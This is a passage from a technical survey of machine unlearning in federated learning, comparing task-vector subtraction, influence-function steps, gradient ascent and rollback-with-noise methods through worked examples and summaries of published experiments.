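| Cars, 0.5 | 85.6 | 2.5 | 86.3 | 0.3 | 74.2 | 81.7 |

(The paper labels the same figures for the leaving client as test accuracy in one place and as training accuracy in another.)

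Santi and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms all its competitors, but they treat low accuracy on the leaving client's data as success, and compared with retraining the method removed far too much. In the worst case, cars with β = 0.5, the leaving client's accuracy fell to 0.3%, while retraining gave 80.1% after its first round. The shared model's overall accuracy was 2.5%, so it no longer worked for anyone, although the method was meant to provide a usable model after one round.

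On both datasets, the damage was greatest at β = 0.5, where the clients' data were most alike, as expected if similar clients have overlapping task vectors. Santi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Later training rounds restored overall accuracy. But on the leaving client's data, simply continuing to train without that client ended closer to the retrained model's accuracy than subtraction did in four of the six settings, and FedEraser ended closer in five.

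In a variant from the same paper, the server avoids subtraction by returning to the pre-trained model and adding the average of the remaining clients' standalone vectors. None of these vectors depends on the leaving client, so the new model contains no trace of it and has no skew. In the example with optima at 3 and 4, the new model lands exactly on 3. On cars with β = 0.5, without the linear approximation, overall accuracy was 80.9% immediately afterwards and 88.5% after further training. Santi and colleagues describe the variant's unlearning as slightly weaker because accuracy on the leaving client's data stayed at 74.0%. A model that never saw that data would be expected to score about that well on it, since retraining gave 80% to 82%. The drawback is that all the remaining clients have to hand over their vectors.

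*GDFA* (CVPR 2026) tries to make subtraction less harmful. When clients hold different kinds of data, their conflicting updates can leave the model in a sharp region, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply. They also produce task vectors that point in different directions and so fail to isolate what the model should forget. *GDFA* first moves the model to a flatter region. The relevant clients then fine-tune it to produce several task vectors, and the server keeps only the components whose direction is consistent across the vectors, merges them and subtracts the result. Moving to a flatter region fits the bound by Zeng and colleagues, in which the possible damage is proportional to the curvature L.

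A summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes gives figures for a simulated federation of 100 clients with unevenly divided data. On CIFAR-10, forget accuracy fell from 97.6% to 1.6%, compared with 0.5% for the retrained model, and retained accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 68.9%. Removal took 32 seconds of server time instead of 1,161. These results are much closer to retraining than those of Santi and colleagues, but the request was of a different kind. The retrained model's 0.5% is far below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes, so the model must have learned nothing from the remaining clients' data that helped with the forget data. This would happen if the leaving client had held all the examples of a class, in which case the subtraction would have no shared knowledge to damage.

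### Suppressing a capability or removing a contribution

Ren and colleagues distinguish between methods meant to remove knowledge from a model and methods meant only to keep it out of the outputs. They place task-vector subtraction in the first group because it changes the weights. But changing the weights can still produce the wrong model. If someone fine-tunes CLIP on car pictures and then withdraws, retraining without those pictures would give the original CLIP. Subtracting the full task vector from the fine-tuned model restores that model exactly. Ilharco and colleagues instead subtracted their vectors from the original CLIP, and average accuracy on the eight tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%. This successfully suppressed a capability, but if the goal had been to remove a contribution, accuracy would have been about 46 points too low.

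*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) proposes separate names for the two goals. Untraining removes the influence of particular examples, and its standard is a model retrained without them. Unlearning, in the paper's narrower sense, removes a whole concept or behaviour, and its standard is a model trained without any example of it, including examples not listed in the request. Removing an honest client is untraining, while making GPT-2 less toxic is unlearning because the comments used for fine-tuning are only examples of the behaviour to be removed.

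The two goals also need different tests. A membership inference attack can help show whether particular examples still influence a model, but it cannot show that a dangerous ability is gone, since the model may have learned that ability from other examples.

Triantafillou and colleagues measure an example's contribution by its memorisation score, the probability that a model answers it correctly after training with it minus the probability after training without it. The corresponding measure for a whole client is the original model's forget accuracy minus the retrained model's.

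The two goals coincide for a client who plants a backdoor, because only its images carry the trigger, and a vector that captures only the response to the trigger could be subtracted in full. A client whose examples the model has hardly memorised is the opposite extreme. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the model should be left as it is to untrain such examples. Yet this client's task vector from the pre-trained weights could be as long as any other client's.

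## How large the reversal should be

The right scale depends on how strongly the leaving client pulled on the shared model. For simple losses, it follows exactly from that client's weight in training. Suppose that training has converged, and that the leaving client's loss and the remaining clients' average loss are quadratic with equal curvature. Let p be the leaving client's weight, b its optimum and a the remaining clients' optimum. Training then ends at a weighted average:

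trained model = (1 − p) × a + p × b

Retraining would end at a, so the removal has to cover a distance of p × (b − a). The leaving client's full task vector runs from the trained model to b, a distance of (1 − p) × (b − a). Dividing the first distance by the second gives

scale for the full task vector = p / (1 − p)

A single new update, as in PUF, usually covers only a fraction s of the way to the client's optimum, so it needs a larger scale:

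scale for an update = p / ((1 − p) × s)

In the worked example, p is 0.5 and one local step covers half the distance, so the scale is 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 2. This scale moved the model from 2 to exactly 0. If the leaving client is one of ten and the other nine have their optimum at 0, the trained model is at 0.4 rather than 2, so there is much less to reverse.

| Leaving client | Local training | Fraction s | Update | Distance to cover | Right scale |
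|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two | One step | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One of two | Three steps | 0.875 | 1.75 | 2 | 1.14 |
| One of two | To convergence | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One of ten | One step | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| One of ten | To convergence | 1 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.11 |

The client in the larger federation has moved the shared model less, but it sends a larger update because the model is farther from the client's optimum. A reversal with a scale of 2 would take that model from 0.4 to −3.2.

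The formula fails if training has not converged. In the worked example, the model is at 1 after the first round and the leaving client's new update is 1.5, so the right scale is 0.67. The right scale rises to 1.2 after the second round and 1.56 after the third, and approaches 2 with further rounds.

Overshooting is easiest when the data to remove is a single example among n, since p is then only 1/n. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, analysed this case for gradient ascent in linear regression. They showed that, apart from terms that vanish as n grows, the squared error on a retained example exceeds the retrained model's by the squared overlap between the removed and retained examples' features, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number and size of the ascent steps. Retraining would move the model by only about 1/n, so almost all the movement from a few ordinary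 ascent steps is overshoot.

### When the clients' curvatures differ

At the trained model, the clients' weighted gradients cancel. The remaining clients' average gradient is therefore −p/(1 − p) times the leaving client's gradient. Newton's method finds the minimum of a quadratic loss in one step, by subtracting the inverse curvature times the gradient. Applied to the remaining clients' loss, it gives

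retrained model = w + p/(1 − p) × inverse curvature of the retained loss × gradient of the leaving client's loss

This is called the influence-function step, after a statistical tool that estimates how a fitted model would change without some of its data. With many weights, the curvature is a matrix called the Hessian, which describes how the gradient for each weight changes as any of the weights changes.

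Negation replaces the inverse of this matrix with a single number. That is enough for a model with one weight, but it can fail with two. Suppose two equal clients train a model with two weights. The remaining client's optimum is (0, 0), and its loss has curvature 1 in the first weight and 3 in the second. The leaving client's optimum is (4, 4), with curvature 1 in both. Training ends at (2, 1), so the task vector is (2, 3), but reaching the retrained model requires subtracting (2, 1). Subtracting the full task vector gives (0, −2), and subtracting a third of it gives (1.33, 0). The best scale gives (0.92, −0.62), which is about half as far from (0, 0) as the original model. The influence-function step divides the task vector's second component by 3 and reaches (0, 0) exactly.

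Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching*, derived the error of weight subtraction without assuming quadratic losses. If the two datasets' weights in training add up to 1, their subtraction is the one above, with scale p/(1 − p). For models trained with a penalty on large weights, what has to be added to the result to reach the retrained model is

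p/(1 − p) × mismatch on the forget data + mismatch on the retained data

Each mismatch is the gradient at the jointly trained model minus the gradient at a model trained on that dataset alone. When the losses are quadratic with equal curvature, the two terms cancel. In other cases, Daheim and colleagues reduce the mismatch by multiplying each task vector by a matrix built from curvature estimates. Plain task arithmetic omits this matrix.

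In *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026) apply the influence-function step in a federation without a server, where clients exchange models with their neighbours. To remove one of N equal clients, they multiply the inverse retained Hessian and that client's gradient by 1/(N − 1), which equals p/(1 − p) for p = 1/N. They prove that when individual examples are removed under strongly convex losses, the leftover error grows at most with the square of the removed fraction. Their instructions for removing a whole client may contain a scaling error. The clients apply the correction with a further weight of 1/N, as they do for individual examples, although the factor 1/(N − 1) already accounts for the removed client's share. Taken literally, the instructions make the correction N times too small, and the worked example would stop at 1 instead of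 0.

The Hessian is also hard to obtain. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, it has more than 10¹⁴ entries. Wu, Tao and colleagues reduce the storage to about the size of the model by using the Fisher information matrix, which approximates the Hessian using gradients. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reuses the squared gradients that adaptive optimisers such as Adam already store. In tests on merging models, these worked about as well as the Fisher matrix.

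The step also needs the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out that a model's owner may no longer have that data, but in a federation the remaining clients hold it. *Forgettable Federated Linear Learning with Certified Data Unlearning* (2023) uses those clients' gradient in the Newton step, which for a quadratic loss works even before training has converged. An exact calculation would take many rounds of communication with all of them, so the method estimates the curvature from pre-training data on the server.

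*Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) avoids storing the Hessian by using conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only the Hessian's products with vectors. But each client uses the Hessian of its own loss. If that loss is quadratic and the client removes all its data, the inverse Hessian times the gradient is the client's task vector with the sign reversed, so the method loses its advantage over negation. The printed formula also has the sign for adding data instead of removing it.

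Mahdavi and colleagues also cap the length of the correction. Without the cap, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.2% to 65.2%. The capped method reduced the success rate of a membership inference attack from 85% to 49.9%, close to the retrained model's 50%. It was much less effective against a backdoor, whose success rate fell only from 84.4% to 71.4%, compared with 9.6% after retraining.

### PUF's scales of 2 and 20

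Mora and colleagues use default scales of 2 in special rounds and 20 in regular ones. With ten equal clients, both scales subtract twice the leaving client's update. If only five equal clients took part in a regular round, each would have a share of one fifth, and a scale of 20 would subtract four times the update.

In a regular round, the remaining clients' updates also contribute to the reversal. Once training has converged, all the updates cancel when weighted by the clients' shares, so the remaining clients' updates subtract the leaving client's weighted update once. The right scale in a regular round is therefore lower by 1. In the worked example it is 3 instead of 4, which is why a scale of 4 overshot to −0.5. The difference hardly matters at a scale of 20.

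When removing one of ten clients, the formula gives a multiple of 2 only if the client's update covers about 5.6% of the distance to that client's optimum. One pass over the data with a small learning rate might well cover that little, but a neural network has no single optimum to use in measuring the distance.

A fixed multiple can suit clients with different amounts of data. A client with twice as much data takes twice as many steps per pass, so p and s rise together while both are small, and the right multiple stays about the same. The multiple is fixed in special rounds but proportional to the client's share in regular rounds.

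The right scale also depends on when the removal request comes. In the ResNet-18 experiments, the clients' learning rate fell by 0.2% per round, to about two thirds of its initial value after 200 rounds. A client that leaves late is taking smaller steps by then, so its update needs a larger scale.

### What happened when researchers varied the scale

Mora and colleagues varied the scale and the number of local passes for the leaving client's last update. More passes brought forget accuracy closer to the retrained model's but made recovery take longer. Raising the scale with a single pass had much the same effect without extra work for the client. This fits the formula, which depends on the scale and s only through their product.

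The results changed little over a range of scales, on both the prostate scans and photographs. When clients made ten passes in every round, the default scales left average gaps in forget accuracy of 3.1 points for special rounds and 1.9 for regular ones, compared with about 2.4 for both with one pass. The defaults still worked, although the formula would give a much smaller scale if the leaving client's last update also came from ten passes.

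Recovery training probably explains much of this tolerance. In the worked example, a special round with scale 1 leaves the model at 1, and one with scale 4 leaves it at −2. Each ordinary round then halves the distance to 0, so the model is within 0.07 of 0 after four rounds with scale 1 and after five with scale 4. Recovery may not correct a network as reliably, especially after too small a reversal, because ordinary training can be slow to remove a client's influence.

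Ilharco and colleagues had no recovery phase, so they chose the scale more carefully. For CLIP, they tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the highest that preserved at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. For GPT-2, they used steps of 0.1 and allowed perplexity on Wikipedia text to rise by at most 0.5.

As the scale rose, task vectors at first reduced accuracy on the target task faster than on ImageNet. Random vectors of the same length reduced both more evenly, so no scaling of them made the model forget the target task while keeping ImageNet accuracy high. The selection rule also pushes both kinds of vector towards the same maximum loss of ImageNet accuracy. Their similar ImageNet results are therefore only weak evidence that the length of the change, rather than its direction, caused that loss.

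Subtraction also worked less well when fine-tuning had improved accuracy only a little. Fine-tuning on a leaving client's data is likely to have this small effect, because the shared model has already trained on that data. Ilharco and colleagues suggest using gradient ascent in such cases and applying only part of the resulting change. With CLIP, this gave a better trade-off between target and ImageNet accuracy than subtracting a task vector. In the worked example, three ascent steps take the model from 2 to −2.75, and 42% of that change would take it to 0.

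*CATA* (2026), which makes an ImageNet model forget several targets in succession, also reports lower overall scores when the scale is too large. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves that, for a class of transformers, negation at a scale that is not too large can remove a task that is unrelated to the retained one or contradicts it. A task counts as removed whenever the model performs badly on it, so even a scale of zero works for unrelated tasks. The theorem therefore does not identify the scale that matches retraining.

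### Sensitivity to fine-tuning settings

A good scale cannot make up for a poor task vector. Kim, Han and Choe (2025), in *NegMerge*, fine-tuned CLIP with many settings and found that accuracy on the data to be forgotten varied by up to 15 points after the task vector was subtracted. The usual remedy is to test about 20 scales for each fine-tuned model and keep the best combination, which takes 600 evaluations for 30 models.

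NegMerge uses all the models instead. It keeps the task vector entries that have the same sign in every vector, sets the rest to zero and averages the vectors. The operator then only has to test 20 scales on one vector, which changes only 5–10% of the weights.

For the smallest CLIP model, this lowered average accuracy on the eight target tasks to 20.8%, compared with 23.6% for the best single vector. ImageNet accuracy was about the same in both cases. On pictures of cars, accuracy was 27.4% after subtracting only the entries with consistent signs and 40.2% after subtracting only the conflicting ones. Using more vectors did not always help, as accuracy on the cars fell from 30.5% with five vectors to 26.0% with fifteen, then rose to 27.4% with thirty.

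In a second experiment, which is closer to client removal, Kim and colleagues made a ResNet-18 forget a random tenth of its CIFAR-10 training images, about the share one client would hold if ten clients split the data evenly. The gap to the retrained model, averaged over retained, forget and test accuracy and a membership inference score, was 1.07 points for NegMerge and 1.62 for the best single vector. On forget accuracy alone, however, the single vector was closer, at 94.9% compared with 94.8% for the retrained model and 96.6% for NegMerge. In a federation, the client would also have to fine-tune the model 10 to 30 times before leaving.

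### Server optimisers and clipping

PUF's published tests used a server that adds the combined update directly to the model. If the server applies updates by another rule, the same scale can move the model by a very different amount.

A server with momentum keeps a running total of past updates. In each round, it multiplies the total by β, a number below 1, adds the new update and moves the model by the result. A negated update therefore acts again in later rounds with strength β, β² and so on, so its total effect is 1/(1 − β) times its original size. With β = 0.9, a scale of 2 eventually acts like a scale of 20, unless later updates counteract it. To correct for this, the operator can multiply the scale by 1 − β or apply the reversal outside the running total. The total should then start again from zero, because it still contains the leaving client's earlier updates.

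Adam instead weakens the effect of the scale. For each weight, it divides a running average of the updates by the square root of a running average of their squares, so a larger update also increases its own divisor. Suppose the two averages decay by factors of 0.9 and 0.99 per round, and a weight's past updates were about as large as its new one before scaling. Ignoring earlier momentum, raising the scale from 2 to 20 makes the step only 4.5 times as large, and raising it from 20 to 200 adds just 12%. Adam also changes the direction of the reversal, because weights with small recent updates move relatively further. The large negated update stays in the average of squares for dozens of rounds, making steps smaller during recovery.

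Many servers clip updates, shortening any that exceed a maximum length, to limit each client's influence. The size of the reversal then depends on whether the server clips before or after multiplying. In the worked example, the leaving client's update has length 1 and is multiplied by 2. If the maximum is 1, clipping first leaves a reversal of length 2, which reaches the retrained model, while clipping afterwards cuts the reversal to 1 and moves the model only halfway there.

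### Choosing a scale without a retrained model

Mora and colleagues chose PUF's scale by comparing forget accuracy with the retrained model's. An operator would have to retrain the model to do the same, which PUF is meant to avoid. The simplest alternative is to reuse a scale from earlier experiments. PUF's defaults worked for two different networks and for both evenly and unevenly distributed data, but all of these tests used federations of ten clients. The formula shows why the defaults may not suit a federation of a different size.

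Ilharco and colleagues' rule needs no retrained model, because it limits only the damage to other abilities. It cannot be used to check whether the reversal has removed the right amount, and it tends to select the largest scale within the limit. In the one-in-ten example, the right scale for the full task vector is 0.11, and a loose limit would allow a much larger one.

The remaining clients could instead measure their loss at several scales and report the results. In the worked example, their loss is 2, 0.5, 0 and 0.5 at scales 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the loss is lowest at the right scale, 2. This method requires no training, but it fails if the model already fits the retained data almost perfectly. The loss would then be lowest at or near a scale of zero, even if the model still contained much of the leaving client's influence.

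Another possible target for forget accuracy is the original model's test accuracy. On evenly divided CIFAR-100, the original ResNet-18 scored 59.9% on test images, within 2 points of the retrained model's forget accuracy. On unevenly divided data, it scored 53.8%, which was 20 points above the retrained model's forget accuracy, so this target would have stopped the removal far too early. Forget accuracy can also change considerably during recovery, so each candidate scale would need its own recovery rounds before its forget accuracy could be compared with the target.

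For uneven data, a small model could help estimate the target. Dolgova and Stich train a small network, which they call a local teacher, on the retained examples most similar to the forget data. They then use its predictions on the forget data as training targets, in place of the retrained model's predictions. In their experiments, the teacher was a ResNet-8 and the main model a ResNet-56. The teacher's accuracy on the forget data could also serve as a rough target when choosing a scale, but a small network may be less accurate than the retrained model, which would make the target too low. In a federation, the remaining clients would also need a summary of the forget data to find similar examples, and that summary could reveal what kind of data the leaving client held.

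## Why reversal differs from retraining

The scale sets how far a reversal moves the model. Adjusting the scale cannot help if the reversal moves the model in the wrong direction, or if the right reversal depends on information the method lacks. Two papers argue that these problems are widespread. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failures of gradient ascent to the resemblance between the data to be forgotten and the data to be retained. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to the order in which the model learned its data.

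### The right accuracy for a typical client

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues begin with forget data chosen at random from the training data, which is what a client holds in an evenly divided federation. Their argument has four steps:

1. The retrained model has never seen the forget data.
2. The forget data come from the same distribution as the test data, so for the retrained model they are simply more test examples.
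3. The retrained model's forget accuracy should therefore be close to its test accuracy.
4. Ascent tries to make the model perform badly on the forget data. The better it succeeds, the less the model resembles the retrained one.

Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results can stray from its expected value, makes the third step exact. If there are |F| forget examples, then for the retrained model

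P(|test accuracy − forget accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2|F|ε²)

where test accuracy means accuracy on the whole distribution rather than on one finite test set. If ten clients share 50,000 images evenly, each holds 5,000. The probability of a gap of 3 points or more is then at most 2 exp(−9), or about 0.00025. The retrained model in the PUF tests on evenly divided CIFAR-100 fits this, with 58.0% on the forget data and 58.3% on test images. For a phone with 100 examples, the bound is much looser. It exceeds 1 for a gap of 3 points, which makes it useless, and falls to 5% only for a gap of about 14 points. For a client with unusual data the second step fails, and no such bound applies.

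The fourth step is weaker than the other three. Removal should lower forget accuracy somewhat, and an ascent that stopped at test accuracy would satisfy the bound. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues go further and conclude that ascent on a random forget set inevitably harms the model, because whatever lowers accuracy on the forget data also lowers it on similar data. The bound does not prove this, because a network that has memorised its training images treats them differently from test images, and a reversal might undo some of the memorisation before it does much other damage. For a typical client with enough data, the bound does rule out very low forget accuracy as a goal.

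Researchers still pursue that goal. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) explicitly maximises the loss on the forget data and limits the resulting instability by taking smaller steps on that data than on the retained data.

### Ascent in the wrong direction

Training on the retained data during the ascent might seem to solve the problem. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues examined this combination, called descent-ascent, in a simplified logistic regression. Each example has one feature, which always points to the correct answer, and the model has one weight w per feature. They replaced the logistic loss with the similar but simpler e^(−w) and added a penalty of (λ/2)w² on large weights. For each feature, the three procedures then minimise:

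- *original training:* (share of all examples with the feature) × e^(−w) + (λ/2)w²
- *retraining:* (share of retained examples with the feature) × e^(−w) + (λ/2)w²
- *descent-ascent:* (share of retained examples − share of forget examples) × e^(−w) + (λ/2)w²

The solution is w = W(share/λ), where "share" is the factor in front of e^(−w) and W is the Lambert function, defined by W(z) × e^(W(z)) = z.

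Suppose that 100 of 1,000 training examples are to be removed. A feature occurs in 5% of those 100 and in 10% of the retained examples, so in 9.5% overall. With λ = 0.01, original training gives the feature a weight of w = 1.71. Retraining gives 1.75, because the feature is slightly more common in the retained data, but descent-ascent lowers the weight to 1.33. The weight moves away from its retrained value from the first step, so stopping early only limits the damage, and leaving the original model unchanged would be better.

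If the feature is equally common in both sets, retraining leaves its weight unchanged, but descent-ascent drives the weight to 0. As λ shrinks, the retrained weight grows without limit, and so does the gap between the two results.

The proof covers features that are no more common in the forget data than in the retained data, but not too much rarer. In this example, they must be at least 9% as common. Retraining and descent-ascent both weaken features that are more common in the forget data, but with enough steps descent-ascent pushes their weights below 0, which retraining never does. The result therefore applies to features the leaving client shares with the others. For features that set an unusual client apart, ascent starts in the right direction, and the difficulty is again knowing when to stop.

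A second example shows that later training on the retained data cannot always repair the damage. Fourteen labelled points lie at four locations, and two of the four positive points at one location must be removed. Ascent on those two exactly cancels training on the other two, so the model learns as if that location were empty. It settles on a boundary that misclassifies both remaining points there, while the retrained model makes only one error on all twelve retained points. The wrong boundary is a local minimum of the loss, so ordinary training does not leave it. Two clients with near-identical records could create the same conflict. Weaker ascent steps would avoid the problem in this example, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues say that a similar counterexample exists for any ratio between the ascent and descent step sizes.

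They acknowledge that their models are very simple and that the proofs do not rule out better ascent-based methods. They also exempt influence-function and certified methods from their criticism because these methods do not try to worsen performance on the forget data. But they note that improving ascent would require examining how the retained data relate to the forget data, which is awkward when the purpose is privacy, and more so in a federation.

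### One hundred models against one hundred

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also tested ascent on ResNet-9, a small image network, trained on CIFAR-10. Training involves chance, so they compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones for every combination of settings. For each image, they measured how strongly each model favoured the correct class over the others, then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two groups' results. A score of 0 means that the groups match. They reported the 95th percentile over images, so that a good average would not obscure poor results on a few images.

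They tried 35 settings for plain ascent and 48 for descent-ascent on nine forget sets. Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it, but the forget set made a difference:

- For ten random images, some runs of plain ascent matched the retrained models without breaking anything. Finding them required the right learning rate and the right stopping time.
- With more random images, some runs moved closer to the retrained models on the forget data but badly damaged the rest.
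- For images with the strongest common influence on the model's predictions, no run showed any sign of success.
- For a set of 100 images with a different pattern of influence, some descent-ascent runs worked, at about a quarter of the cost of retraining. The images made up 0.2% of the training data.

The successes on ten images also show how published results can mislead. Even plain ascent can look effective if someone tries many settings, compares the results with retrained models, and picks the best one.

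*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) offers an explanation for why some runs do nothing and others break the model. Removal starts near a minimum of the training loss, and the forgetting steps either stay close to that minimum or diverge from it, depending on the curvature there and on how similar the examples' gradients are. The paper counts divergence as successful unlearning, but a model that has left its minimum may still be far from the retrained one.

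The largest forget set had 500 images, or 1% of the data, while one of ten equal clients would hold 10%. Larger sets were harder to remove, which suggests that removing a whole client by ascent would be harder still, but none of the experiments involved federated training or recovery rounds.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also warn against testing on MNIST, because its digits are so alike that removing 10% of them has little effect. The original models' divergence from the retrained ones was 1.79 on the forget data and 1.71 on validation data, so a method that did nothing would look almost perfect. Many of the federated experiments described earlier used MNIST, though those with a backdoor avoid the problem.

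### Two histories and one removal rule

Yu and colleagues' argument does not depend on how similar the two sets of data are. They consider *local* methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget data, and models trained in stages, each with different data. Their reasoning is:

1. Two models can learn from the same datasets in different orders and end with different weights.
2. A local method does not know the order, so it treats both models alike.
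3. The model that retraining would produce is the same target for both.
4. If the method drives the two models apart, at most one of them can end up close to that target.

They proved the fourth step for gradient ascent in linear regression with more weights than examples. One model trains on dataset A and then B, the other on B and then A, and in each stage a penalty keeps the weights close to their previous values. Both then take the same ascent steps on k forget examples. After enough steps t, the mean squared difference between their predictions on m test examples is at least

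(σ² × d² / 4m) × (1 + ρ)^(2t)

Here d is the length of the part of the initial weight difference that lies along the forget examples' features. The number σ measures how much differences in those directions affect the test predictions, and ρ is a growth rate proportional to the ascent step size. All three are positive with probability 1 if the data come from continuous distributions and there are at least k test examples.

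The core of the proof is short. With forget features X, labels y and step size η, an ascent step on the squared error is

new weights = weights + (2η/k) × Xᵀ(X × weights − y)

Subtracting this equation for one model from the same equation for the other eliminates the labels and leaves

new difference = (I + M) × old difference, where M = (2η/k) × XᵀX

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. M stretches any difference along the forget features and does not affect differences at right angles to them. Differences along the forget features therefore grow exponentially and eventually dominate.

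In the worked example, I + M is the factor 1.5 by which each ascent step multiplies a model's distance from 4. Two models at 2 and 1.9 start 0.1 apart and are 5.8 apart after ten steps. By then, both are more than 100 away from the retrained model. The theorem's result is therefore strongest when the ascent has run long enough to ruin both models.

The third step of the argument is also questionable. If training proceeds in stages, retraining should arguably follow the same stages without the forget data, which gives each model its own target. The theorem still holds in the long run, because the two targets stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models diverge without limit. But the objection weakens the argument for short removals, where retraining might have produced the same difference between the two models.

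### Language models trained in different orders

To test whether the divergence appears early, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen language models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, in four stages: following instructions, facts about TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They placed the refusal stage first, second, third or last and kept the other stages in the same order. They then made every model unlearn the refusals in one pass over the refusal data, using gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, a variant of NPO that does not compare the model with an earlier version.

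The table shows how much gradient ascent reduced the average log probability of refusals, including 20 paraphrases. Higher numbers mean more forgetting.

| Position of refusals in training | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
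| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

Models that had learned the refusals last forgot them least, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. In Qwen 14B, refusals even became more likely. The effect appeared in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Both exceptions were Qwen models with SimNPO, though the paper's text mentions only one. The order also affected other abilities. For the two largest models, the change in mathematics accuracy after unlearning differed by more than 20 points between orders.

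Some models that made almost the same predictions before unlearning diverged within a few steps, so different starting points do not fully explain the results. Repeating the Qwen 1.5B experiment with four random seeds gave the same pattern.

In a smaller experiment, Llama 3B learned a refusal and two phrasings of an unsafe answer, in each of the six possible orders, and then unlearned one of the phrasings. The other phrasing also became less likely than the refusal, but only in the two orders where the model had learned the removed phrasing first. In the other four, the model forgot the removed phrasing but would still give the same answer in other words.

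Yu and colleagues showed experimentally that the result of a local method depends on training history, so it would closely match a retrained model only by luck. They did not measure how far their results were from a retrained model.

*Form and Function* (2026) concludes that, for optimisers that keep a memory of past steps, recent data are easier to remove because their influence has not spread far. The recency effect might suggest the opposite, that a client should wait before asking to leave, but the two findings concern different operations. Subtraction also works best on recent updates, because of skew, even though ascent may be slowest then.

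The order of removals, like the order of training, can affect the final model. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), which used a different editing method, found that removing concepts from a language model in a different order produced a different model, and that the effect was larger when the concepts overlapped. If several similar clients leave one after another, the result may therefore depend on the order in which they leave.

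### How much of this applies to a federation

Path dependence is strongest when training has distinct stages. If every client takes part in every round, no client's data come first or last. Stages appear when clients join late, take part rarely, or fine-tune a model that others trained.

A PUF special round and plain ascent by the leaving client are both local in Yu and colleagues' sense, because the new update depends only on the current model and that client's data. Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that use retained data, change the original training or carry a certificate. Most complete removal procedures are therefore exempt, since recovery rounds train on retained data and stored updates partly record the training path.

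In the worked example, a special round with scale 2 takes a model at 2 to 0 and another at 1.9 to −0.2, which doubles the gap between them from 0.1 to 0.2. Each ordinary recovery round with the remaining client then halves the gap, so after four rounds it is about 0.01. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026), which examined the loss along the shortest path from an original to a retrained model, likewise describes removal as partial retraining rather than a return to an earlier state.

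But falling outside the theorem does not show that a method works. Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues (2024) show in *SIFU* why recovery training gives no guarantee. In linear regression with more features than examples, some directions in weight space have no effect on the loss. Gradient descent never changes the weights in those directions, so the final model keeps its starting values there. Suppose the worked example had a second weight that only the leaving client's data affected. Retraining would leave it at its initial value, while recovery rounds would leave it wherever the reversal had put it. This difference would not affect the loss on the remaining clients' data, but it could change the model's answers on the forget data.

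Yu and colleagues conclude that a removal method for models trained in stages can have at most two of three properties: matching retraining, using only gradients on the forget data, and working without the training history. Methods with a formal guarantee lack at least one of the last two properties and still match retraining only approximately.

### Rolling back and adding noise

SIFU, which stands for Sequential Informed Federated Unlearning, does not try to reach the retrained model exactly. The server limits how far the cleaned model can be from it and then adds enough random noise to hide the difference. The guarantee, called (ε, δ)-unlearning, is that for every set S of possible models

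P(cleaned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged, where both have had the noise added. When ε and δ are small, even someone who can inspect the weights can hardly tell which of the two they have.

The procedure has four steps:

1. In each round, the server calculates Δ, the distance between the average update with a given client and the average without it. From these distances it computes a bound Ψ on the client's total influence on the model so far.
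2. When the client leaves, the server returns to the latest model for which Ψ was still below a threshold.
3. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight.
4. The remaining clients train from there.

The bound after n rounds, with K local steps per round, is

Ψ(n) = sum over rounds s = 0 to n − 1 of B^(K(n − s − 1)) × Δ(s)

and the threshold for Ψ is ε × σ / √(2 ln(1.25/δ)). The factor B describes how an early difference develops during later training. It is below 1 for strongly convex losses, 1 for other convex losses and above 1 for non-convex ones, such as those of neural networks. All three cases require smooth losses.

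In the worked example, Δ is 1 in every round. With B = 1, the bound on the model's distance from the retrained one is 1, 2 and 3 after the first three rounds, while the actual distance is 1, 1.5 and 1.75. For ε = 10, δ = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the threshold is about 1.6. Only the first bound is below it, so the server would return to the model it had after round 1, where w = 1, and add noise. Training with the remaining client would then bring w towards 0.

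Fraboni and colleagues tested SIFU with 100 clients, each holding 100 examples, on five image datasets. In each of three successive requests, ten clients asked to leave. SIFU removed their influence about as well as retraining from scratch and was 52% faster on average. FedEraser needed 12% more rounds than retraining. When the server added noise to the final model instead of rolling back, the noise was so large that training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 could not recover.

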